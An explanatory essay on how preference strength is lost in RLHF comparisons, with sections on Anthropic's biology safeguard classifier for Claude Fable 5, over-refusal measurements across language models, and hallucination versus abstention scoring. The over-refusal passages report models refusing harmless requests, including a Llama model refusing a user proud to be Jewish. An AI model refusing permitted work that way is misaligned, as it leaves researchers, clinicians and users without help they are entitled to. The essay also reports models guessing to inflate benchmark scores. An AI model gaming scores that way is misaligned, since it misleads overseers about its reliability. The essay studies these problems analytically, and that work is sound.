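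The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2. Suppose two designers agree on both judgements and disagree only in degree, with one caring more about prompt 1 and the other more about prompt 2. They would label every comparison identically, so the algorithm would pick the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

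A model that could improve on every prompt at once would avoid the problem. To see whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during direct preference optimisation, a common training method that needs no separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### How the Bradley–Terry model infers strength

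Developers do get numbers out of comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the assumption about log-odds that Shapira and colleagues used in their analysis of flattery, which means that a rater picks answer 2 over answer 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. If raters pick answer 2 half the time, the rewards are equal. If they pick it 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 1, and if they pick it 99% of the time, by 4.6.

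How often raters choose an answer shows how reliably they can tell that it is better, not how much the improvement matters. Choice rates can therefore overstate a trivial difference that is easy to see. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. If raters choose the better answer 99% of the time in both cases, both improvements score 4.6 in log-odds. For the spelling fix to score only 0.2, nearly half the raters would have to choose the misspelt version.

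Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to estimate how often people would prefer one answer to the other from comparisons of similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum make a weaker argument against Bradley–Terry, based on their finding that the preference strengths people report cluster more tightly than a logistic curve. But the model restricts only the randomness in judgements of a given pair, not how strengths vary between pairs.

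### Asking what an improvement is worth

One remedy is to ask raters for the most they would happily pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five raters labelled over 25,000 pairs this way. For some pairs, they stated the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The raters reported that each label took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

One pair had a high value, 6.34 after rescaling. The better answer listed common data structures, and the worse one was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

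Training then minimises the squared error between the stated value and the difference in the two answers' rewards. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough accurate labels this always selects the preferred model. On held-out pairs, the error in predicting stated values was 55.92% lower than after training on comparisons. That shows the values aren't pure noise, but the test favours the model trained on them, because only that model was trained to reduce this error.

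A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated values favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so knowing the strength of a preference usually made no difference, but in those 48 the stated values were right 92% of the time.

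Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot both ways. The first five rows of the table show how often each version favoured the answer raters had preferred.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on stated values |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
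| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on stated values shifted the model's focus from style to substance. But both versions performed close to chance overall, and on matters of substance both favoured the worse answer more than half the time. The size of the gain also depended heavily on the setting that keeps the model near its starting point. When Whitfill and Slocum cut this setting to a tenth, the version trained on stated values rose to 65.0% on all pairs and the other fell to 50.0%. The two versions hardly differed on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

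The gain was much larger in a simulation where a reward model supplied the exact strength of every preference. Training on strengths achieved 50% more reward than training on comparisons, and it was ahead after 2,000 steps even when the other method had taken more than 14,000. The simulated labels had no noise, so this result is closer to the most that strength labels could offer than to the gain from five people entering labels in a text box.

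### Whether people can put a number on it

The traditional reason for preferring comparisons to numerical scores is that comparisons are thought to be less noisy. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Half of the workers, chosen at random, gave a number for each item, and the rest said which of two items had the higher value. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could compare the two groups' answers.

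| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and less noisy in all seven tasks. (Taglines have no correct ranking, so the error for that task is how often workers disagreed.) But a score carries more information than a comparison, which can make up for the noise. When Shah and colleagues estimated the actual quantities from five workers' answers, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for distances, but scores were very slightly better for spelling mistakes. They advise collecting a few labels of each kind and measuring the noise before choosing between them.

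This evidence counts less against willingness to pay than it seems. The workers scored each item alone, whereas Whitfill and Slocum's raters compared two answers first and then put a number on the difference. That may be why adding the number took them so little extra time. The tagline task, the closest of the seven to judging a chatbot's writing, also showed almost no difference in noise. Still, when several of Whitfill and Slocum's raters judged the same pairs, they agreed only about 67% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers to hard, value-laden questions often express no real preference, in which case a price would only add false precision. The paper suggests treating the consistency of a person's attitude as a sign of its strength.

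The payments in the experiment were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. They also assume that a dollar is always worth the same. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) notes that when it isn't, measuring strength in money can rank preferences wrongly, especially weak ones. For example, if the value of money grows with its logarithm, two people who would benefit equally from a better answer would give up the same fraction of their wealth, so someone with $1,000 might pay $10 and someone with $100,000 might pay $1,000.

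Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's values by their standard deviation, which removes most differences of this kind but also removes real ones. A rater who thinks every improvement is trivial gets as much influence as one who thinks many of them are vital. Each rater also labelled different pairs for training, so a rater who happened to see the more serious errors would have the values for those errors scaled down.

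Developers could get the strength of a preference from other signals. Some already collect graded labels such as "much better", and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces ad hoc methods for using them with a statistical model that predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from signals such as how long a rater took to choose, which requires no extra labelling. Neither signal measures strength in a natural unit. "Much better" could mean 1.5 times or 500 times as important as "slightly better". If model A gives one much better answer and model B gives two slightly better ones, model A is better only if "much better" is more than twice as important as "slightly better".

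### When many users share one model

The theorem concerns a single set of preferences, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's. A chatbot's users have differing preferences, and combining their comparisons loses information in another way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, so how often a user picks one answer over another reflects how strongly they prefer it. The researchers still find that comparisons from the whole population can fail to reveal which answer is best on average.

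They measure the loss as distortion: the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. A number s sets how reliably users choose the answer they like better, so that a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one with probability 1 / (1 + e^s). If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

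(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

If users make that worst choice 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the minimum is 2.34. Even with unlimited comparisons, a developer might then achieve only 43% of the possible average utility.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences and a large majority with weak ones. The table gives an example for s = 4.6, with one special answer and many ordinary ones.

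| Users | Utility of the special answer | Utility of each ordinary answer | How often they choose the special answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (10.5%) | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Majority (89.5%) | 0 | 0.05 | 44% |
| All users, on average | 0.105 | 0.045 | 50% |

The special answer is 2.3 times as good as the others on average, but it wins exactly half its comparisons, as does every ordinary answer, so nothing in the data distinguishes it. The majority's mild preference cancels the minority's strong one because a probability can't rise above 100%, which limits how much a strong preference can affect the win rate.

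Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any other mix the model is allowed to produce. RLHF without a limit on KL divergence does worse. It settles on the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, and its distortion could be as high as about 5.5 at s = 4.6. With a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. The reward model fits the pairs that raters compare most often at the expense of rare ones, and a language model that must stay near its starting point may be able to choose only among answers from the rare pairs.

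That last result now looks less alarming, because Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to write. They find that RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the minimum when the two sets of answers match.

Asking each person for a second comparison can recover some of the lost information. A population that is indifferent between two answers and one split between strong opposing camps both produce a 50–50 result on a single comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, reports that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild conditions, because a camp member's answers are correlated while an indifferent person's are not.

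Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, adapt the mix to the groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or people who work from home, rather than giving everyone the same one. They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Among six overlapping groups, the worst-served had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning for the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.12, so learning a single mix from everybody's comparisons left that group worse off than no learning at all. If everyone in a group has the same favourite, the strength of their preferences no longer matters, because nobody has to give anything up for anyone else.

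### Stating an attitude to risk or showing it

A person who can't easily say how much a better answer is worth to them might still be able to describe in words the trade-offs they want. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this with attitudes to risk in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. These attitudes are mostly a matter of degree, since most people want a higher average payment and less uncertainty but differ in how much of one they would give up for the other.

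The 267 participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%. An agent given no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, so the instructions added 6 percentage points and the choices added 9.

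Two choices between lotteries with no obvious winner did as well as the written instructions. Choices where one lottery was plainly better were less informative because nearly everyone picked it, and two of them raised accuracy only to 68%.

The problem was mainly in how participants wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent using them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239. Participants also often misjudged which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, but when participants had to pick one of the two agents, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably more than chance.

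Precise requests may match how people rate answers better than general ones do. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that what people said about the length of chatbot answers tracked how much weight they gave length when rating them, while their broader priorities had almost no relation to measurable features of the text.

Choices between lotteries are also ordinal feedback, but they reveal how much better one outcome is than another, because each option gives up something the other offers. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't rule this out, and they suggest lottery choices as a future way to measure preference strength. Suppose a rater is indifferent between fixing the spelling for certain and a 1-in-500 chance of fixing the medical error. Under expected utility theory, the medical fix is then worth 500 times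 as much, which is the ratio of 100 to 0.2 in Whitfill and Slocum's example. But people often depart from that theory. Three quarters of Ellis and Huang's participants did so at least once in the choices designed to test it, and the more often participants did so, the less accurately either agent predicted their choices.

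## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

In 2026, Anthropic had to choose which biology questions Claude Fable 5 should answer. A dangerous answer could help someone make a biological weapon, while an unnecessary block leaves a student or doctor with a somewhat worse answer. Like a rater comparing a medical error with a spelling mistake, Anthropic had to decide how many small harms outweigh one large one. It blocked nearly all biology questions at the launch on June 9 and loosened the filter on August 7.

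The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what Fable 5 writes. When it flags something, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the user sees a notice. The fallback model was Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5 by August. Users could see when a fallback happened from the start, but they could not see the original restriction on developing frontier models.

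### Why the filter started out so broad

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer trusting this approach. It was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with high-risk research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, even though they had not been trained for the task. The virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. According to the system card, Anthropic thinks that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

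Harmful and beneficial biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research.

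Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise, but it estimated that this would take weeks or months. Instead, it released the model with safeguards that it admitted were "stricter than would be ideal". Biologists were little worse off than the day before the launch, since Opus 4.8 still answered their questions, and people in other fields gained a better model. But biologists were much worse off than they would have been with an unfiltered Fable 5.

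In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but that figure includes users who never ask about biology. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 in laboratory management systems that do no research. The filter also interfered with medical care. When Anthropic loosened the filter, it promised fewer fallbacks for people trying to understand symptoms or lab results, and more help for healthcare professionals with clinical tasks.

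Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's filter includes a safety margin, a band of content that the classifier blocks even though it is very likely harmless. A diagram in the August announcement arranges questions from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right, with dual-use questions, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, in between. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary, which Anthropic set far to the left in June, so the margin included many questions that were almost certainly harmless.

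### Ten dangerous questions in a million

Suppose people ask a million biology questions, of which ten are dangerous. A strict setting of the filter catches 99% of the dangerous questions and blocks 30% of the harmless ones. A looser setting catches 95% and blocks 3%. The last two columns of the table show each setting's total harm, measured in false alarms, as judged by someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms and by someone who thinks it is as bad as a million.

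| Setting | Dangerous questions missed | Harmless questions blocked | Cost if a miss counts as 100,000 | Cost if a miss counts as 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Looser | 0.5 | about 30,000 | 80,000 | 530,000 |
| Strict | 0.1 | about 300,000 | 310,000 | 400,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | about 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Compared with the looser setting, the strict one prevents 0.4 more misses and blocks about 270,000 more harmless questions. The strict setting is therefore worth choosing over the looser one only if a miss is at least as bad as about 270,000 / 0.4 = 675,000 false alarms. Both people in the table prefer either setting to no filter, so they agree on the direction, but they disagree on the degree because one would choose the looser setting and the other the strict one.

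Whether 675,000 is a lot depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a false alarm costs the user 10 cents and a missed question has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people. At the earlier figure of $11.6 million per life, the expected cost of a miss is $116,000. That equals the cost of 1.16 million false alarms, so the strict setting is better. If a false alarm costs a dollar instead, a miss costs as much as 116,000 false alarms, and the looser setting is better.

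The two harms also fall on different people. False alarms affect people with harmless questions, some of whom are also charged for the blocked requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier stops before Fable has written anything, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The classifier also checks files and search results, so it can block a request because of text the user didn't write. Patients are harmed too if the filter slows medical research.

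A miss would mainly harm the victims of an attack, who may never have used Claude. Anthropic loses customers through false alarms and would share the blame for a catastrophe, but it hears much more about false alarms. Users notice when the filter blocks a harmless question, and Anthropic asks them to report it. The people put at risk by a miss wouldn't know it had happened. A company that set its threshold by complaints alone would keep loosening the filter, much as OpenAI's reliance on users' approval made ChatGPT more flattering.

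### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

Raising the threshold, the score at which the filter blocks a question, reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous questions through. A better classifier can reduce both errors because its scores for harmless and dangerous questions overlap less.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

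d′ = z(share of dangerous questions caught) − z(share of harmless questions blocked).

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the scores of harmless and dangerous questions follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two curves, and moving the threshold doesn't change it.

In the example, the strict setting has a d′ of 2.33 + 0.52 = 2.85, and the looser one 1.64 + 1.88 = 3.52. Under the equal-width assumption, a designer therefore couldn't switch between them just by moving the threshold. The table shows what each kind of change would achieve.

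| Change to the filter | Dangerous questions caught | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict setting) | 99% | 30% |
| Higher threshold, same classifier | 83% | 3% |
| Higher threshold, better classifier | 95% | 3% |
| Better classifier, same catch rate | 99% | 12% |

With the original classifier, cutting false alarms to 3% would raise misses from 0.1 to 1.7 out of ten. With the better classifier, the same cut would raise misses to 0.5. The designer could instead use the better classifier to keep misses at 0.1 and still block far fewer harmless questions.

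The August update mainly improved the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Moving a threshold alone wouldn't require any of this. But the boundary in Anthropic's diagram also moves to the right, so the safety margin shrank.

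A better classifier can justify a smaller margin even if Anthropic cares about misses as much as before. Suppose the strict setting was exactly right given how a designer weighed missing a dangerous question against blocking a harmless one. With the better classifier and the same weights, the best setting would catch about 99.4% of dangerous questions and block about 15% of harmless ones. The boundary moves because fewer harmless questions now look suspicious.

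In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but we can infer almost nothing about misses from this figure. The strict filter in the example blocks about 300,000 questions, of which only ten or so are dangerous, so it could block 85% fewer while missing every dangerous one. The announcement gives no catch rate from before or after the change. Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This makes a large fall in the catch rate unlikely, but misses could still have risen slightly. To someone who thinks a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, a fall in the catch rate from 99% to 98% would be as bad as blocking 100,000 more harmless questions.

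### Over-refusal in 21 language models

Many language models refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used four sets of test prompts to measure how often 21 open-weight models turn down harmless requests (over-refusal) and produce unsafe content in response to harmful ones (harmful compliance). Two of these models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also judged the responses. The table gives five of the results on OR-Bench, a test set whose harmless prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones, which makes over-refusal more likely than in everyday use.

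| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, although Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama as a conservative model that over-refuses more in return for greater safety.

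The correlation doesn't show that a designer can make one model refuse less without increasing harmful compliance. Each model appears at a single setting, and the models differ in how well they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llama and DeepSeek look like a tradeoff, since each is better on one measure, while Airavata is worse than Qwen on both. Pairs like the first lower the correlation and pairs like the second raise it, so the two can cancel out even if moving any single model's threshold always reduces one error and increases the other. To measure that tradeoff, researchers would have to vary one model's threshold and record both errors at each setting.

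The correlation is also imprecise. With 21 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. The two judges largely agreed about over-refusal but often disagreed about harmful compliance, and that kind of noise tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is.

Refusal rates were more similar within a model family than between families, even across generations and sizes. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that refusal rates depend more on developers' choices in the later stages of training than on a model's design. Models also wrongly refused harmless prompts about some demographic groups more often than others. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

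### Errors near the boundary

Anthropic's safety margin covers questions close to the boundary, where errors are most likely. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) offers indirect evidence that errors are concentrated there. Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and two rewordings of each, then gave them the same requests in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 98.8% of the time for requests it nearly always answered and 96.5% for those it nearly always refused. Its accuracy was 77.8% for requests it usually but not always answered. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 66.0% in the same comparison.

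Part of this drop is inevitable, because inconsistent behaviour is hard to predict, and predicting one's own refusals is a different task from detecting danger. But weapons were the hardest topic overall, and Gondil suggests this is because legitimate interests such as history and chemistry overlap with harmful ones. Legitimate and harmful interests also overlap in biology.

The study also shows how much a badly placed threshold can reduce accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29, compared with 2.40 for GPT-5.2, so it was better at distinguishing the requests it would refuse from those it would answer. But it predicted refusal far too readily, and only 80.0% of its predictions were right, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2.

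Better training examples can reduce false refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, noticed that the sample refusals in safety training usually contain a stock apology and a reason. They suspected that a model learns to link the apology to alarming words, and so refuses harmless requests such as how to blow up a balloon. They trained small models on refusals containing the apology, the reason or both.

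Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test set after training on both parts, and 71% after training on the reasons alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the reasons named the specific danger in each request, the model answered 80% of the harmless questions and complied with 4% and 5% of the requests in the two harmful sets.

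Some of this improvement came from better discrimination and some from a shifted threshold. When the d′ formula is applied to these rates, Llama's score rises from 1.8 to 2.6 with the first set of harmful requests and to 2.1 with the second, so it did get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral-7B went from answering 49% of the harmless questions to 75%, but its d′ rose only from 2.3 to 2.4 on the first set. Most of its change was therefore a greater tendency to answer everything. These figures are rough because the published rates are rounded, but they show why a fall in false refusals should be reported together with a measure of misses.

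Kim and Kim studied models that write their own refusals, whereas Anthropic's filter is a separate classifier. But Anthropic, like Kim and Kim, tried to make its training examples more specific about what is harmful.

### The questions that stay blocked

After the August update, Fable 5 still handed over dual-use questions in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. A more precise classifier of the same kind won't help these researchers, because it would correctly classify their questions as dual-use and block them. Rival developers of frontier models are in a similar position, but Anthropic wants to help the biologists.

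A virologist and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words, so the filter needs information about who is asking. Suppose a miss is as bad as a million false alarms. The filter should then block a question when the probability that the asker means harm is above about one in a million. If one in 100,000 members of the public who ask a certain question means harm, but only one in ten million vetted scientists who ask it does, the filter should block the public and let the scientists have the answer. Vetting therefore reduces false alarms without loosening the filter for anyone else.

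Anthropic promised such a route at the launch, at first for a small number of researchers. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to Mythos and other models with looser biology safeguards. In early September, IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) called the programme "recently expanded". OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions with existing service agreements. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Students and independent researchers find it harder to get access through institutional vetting, so false alarms still hinder some of their work.

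Fable 5.2, released on November 9, still has strong biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser ones. The stronger safeguards seem to have little effect on scientific work as a whole. In a table of test results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For protein design, which is much closer to the work the filter targets, the table gives a score only for Mythos 5.2.

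The right threshold also changes as models improve, because the harm from a miss depends on how much more the main model can do than the fallback model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk. But he doubted that tests like these would warn of a sudden jump in ability. If such a jump made a miss ten times as harmful, a filter with the same classifier would have to block more harmless questions again.

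## When a language model should answer and when it should say it does not know

Anthropic's biology filter holds back answers that might be dangerous, and a language model also needs a rule for holding back answers that might be wrong. A model that answers too readily will state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. One that holds back too readily will say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. Developers and users all prefer a right answer to no answer, and no answer to a wrong one, so they agree on direction. They can still disagree on degree, which here means how many unanswered questions are worth accepting to avoid one false answer.

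In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual tests discourage that answer.

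### The penalty that makes guessing stop paying

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing raises the average score even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers compare models and training methods by these scores, so they tend to select models that guess.

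Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. It is then a false alarm that costs L, and an unused right answer is a miss that costs 1, so by the threshold rule answering pays when

p > L / (1 + L).

To make a chosen threshold t the break-even point, the designer sets L = t / (1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
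| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining, and nothing for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

Some school exams have long penalised wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds the idea of stating the penalty in each question, which it calls an open rubric. A model that follows the stated rule can guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when the penalty is high. If the rule is hidden, a model that abstains when unsure will score lower than one that always guesses on some tests and higher on others. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour rank a right answer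 above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They don't settle when a model should abstain because, like the preference labels discussed earlier, they don't specify how much better one outcome is than another.

### Similar accuracy, three times the errors

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns of the table add the score per 100 questions under different penalties.

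| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is more accurate than the newer model, but it scores lower once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, the newer one was more accurate, so o4-mini's lead did not come from greater knowledge. With a penalty of 1 point, the newer model still answered too often. It was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so it would have scored higher by answering none.

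The 2026 paper also shows how accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy, having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. Losing 10 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 19 wrong ones is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

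Kalai and colleagues then told four leading models of late 2025 what the thresholds were. All four moved in the right direction, abstaining more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Wrong probabilities or the wrong threshold

A model can score below zero because its confidence is wrong or because it answers when its confidence is too low. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and not answering scores 0, so a model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to a group of answers, but only 70% of them are right. It applies the 80% threshold correctly and answers. Model B correctly assigns 70% confidence to the same answers, but it uses a threshold of 60%, so it answers too. Both lose an average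 of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5 points per question, and the two errors can't be told apart from the answers or the score alone.

To tell models A and B apart, a tester needs each model's confidence on every question, including those it would decline. The tester can then compare confidence with accuracy to find that A is overconfident by 20 points, and with the decision to answer to find that B starts answering at 60% confidence instead of 80%.

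Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used this approach on four models. They first gave each model four-option questions with no way to abstain and recorded its confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and fitted a curve for the probability of abstaining at each level of confidence. The model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. For example, if the log-odds of abstaining are 8 − 10 × confidence, the threshold is 0.8. In one model, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it made the model abstain less and lowering it made the model abstain more, which is good evidence that confidence drove the decision.

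Model A needs recalibration. Its designer can test it on questions with known answers, find that answers it gives 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and correct the number before comparing it with the threshold. Raising the threshold to 95% would also stop A from answering these questions, much as Elkan suggested finding the right cutoff by experiment. But that threshold would also block the answers for another user who wants any answer at least 60% likely to be right, while recalibration would let A answer that user and still withhold the answers from the first.

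Recalibrating Model B would change nothing, because its probabilities are already well calibrated. It needs a rule that makes it abstain when its confidence is below 80%. Training B to report lower confidence until it abstained often enough would compensate for the bad threshold, but it would make the probabilities less accurate.

Neither repair is enough if a model can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but with a confidence threshold of 80% it will never answer.

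### Small models that ignore the stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, looked for these faults in 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The models had reacted to the wording and not the threshold, since raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that line in place lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

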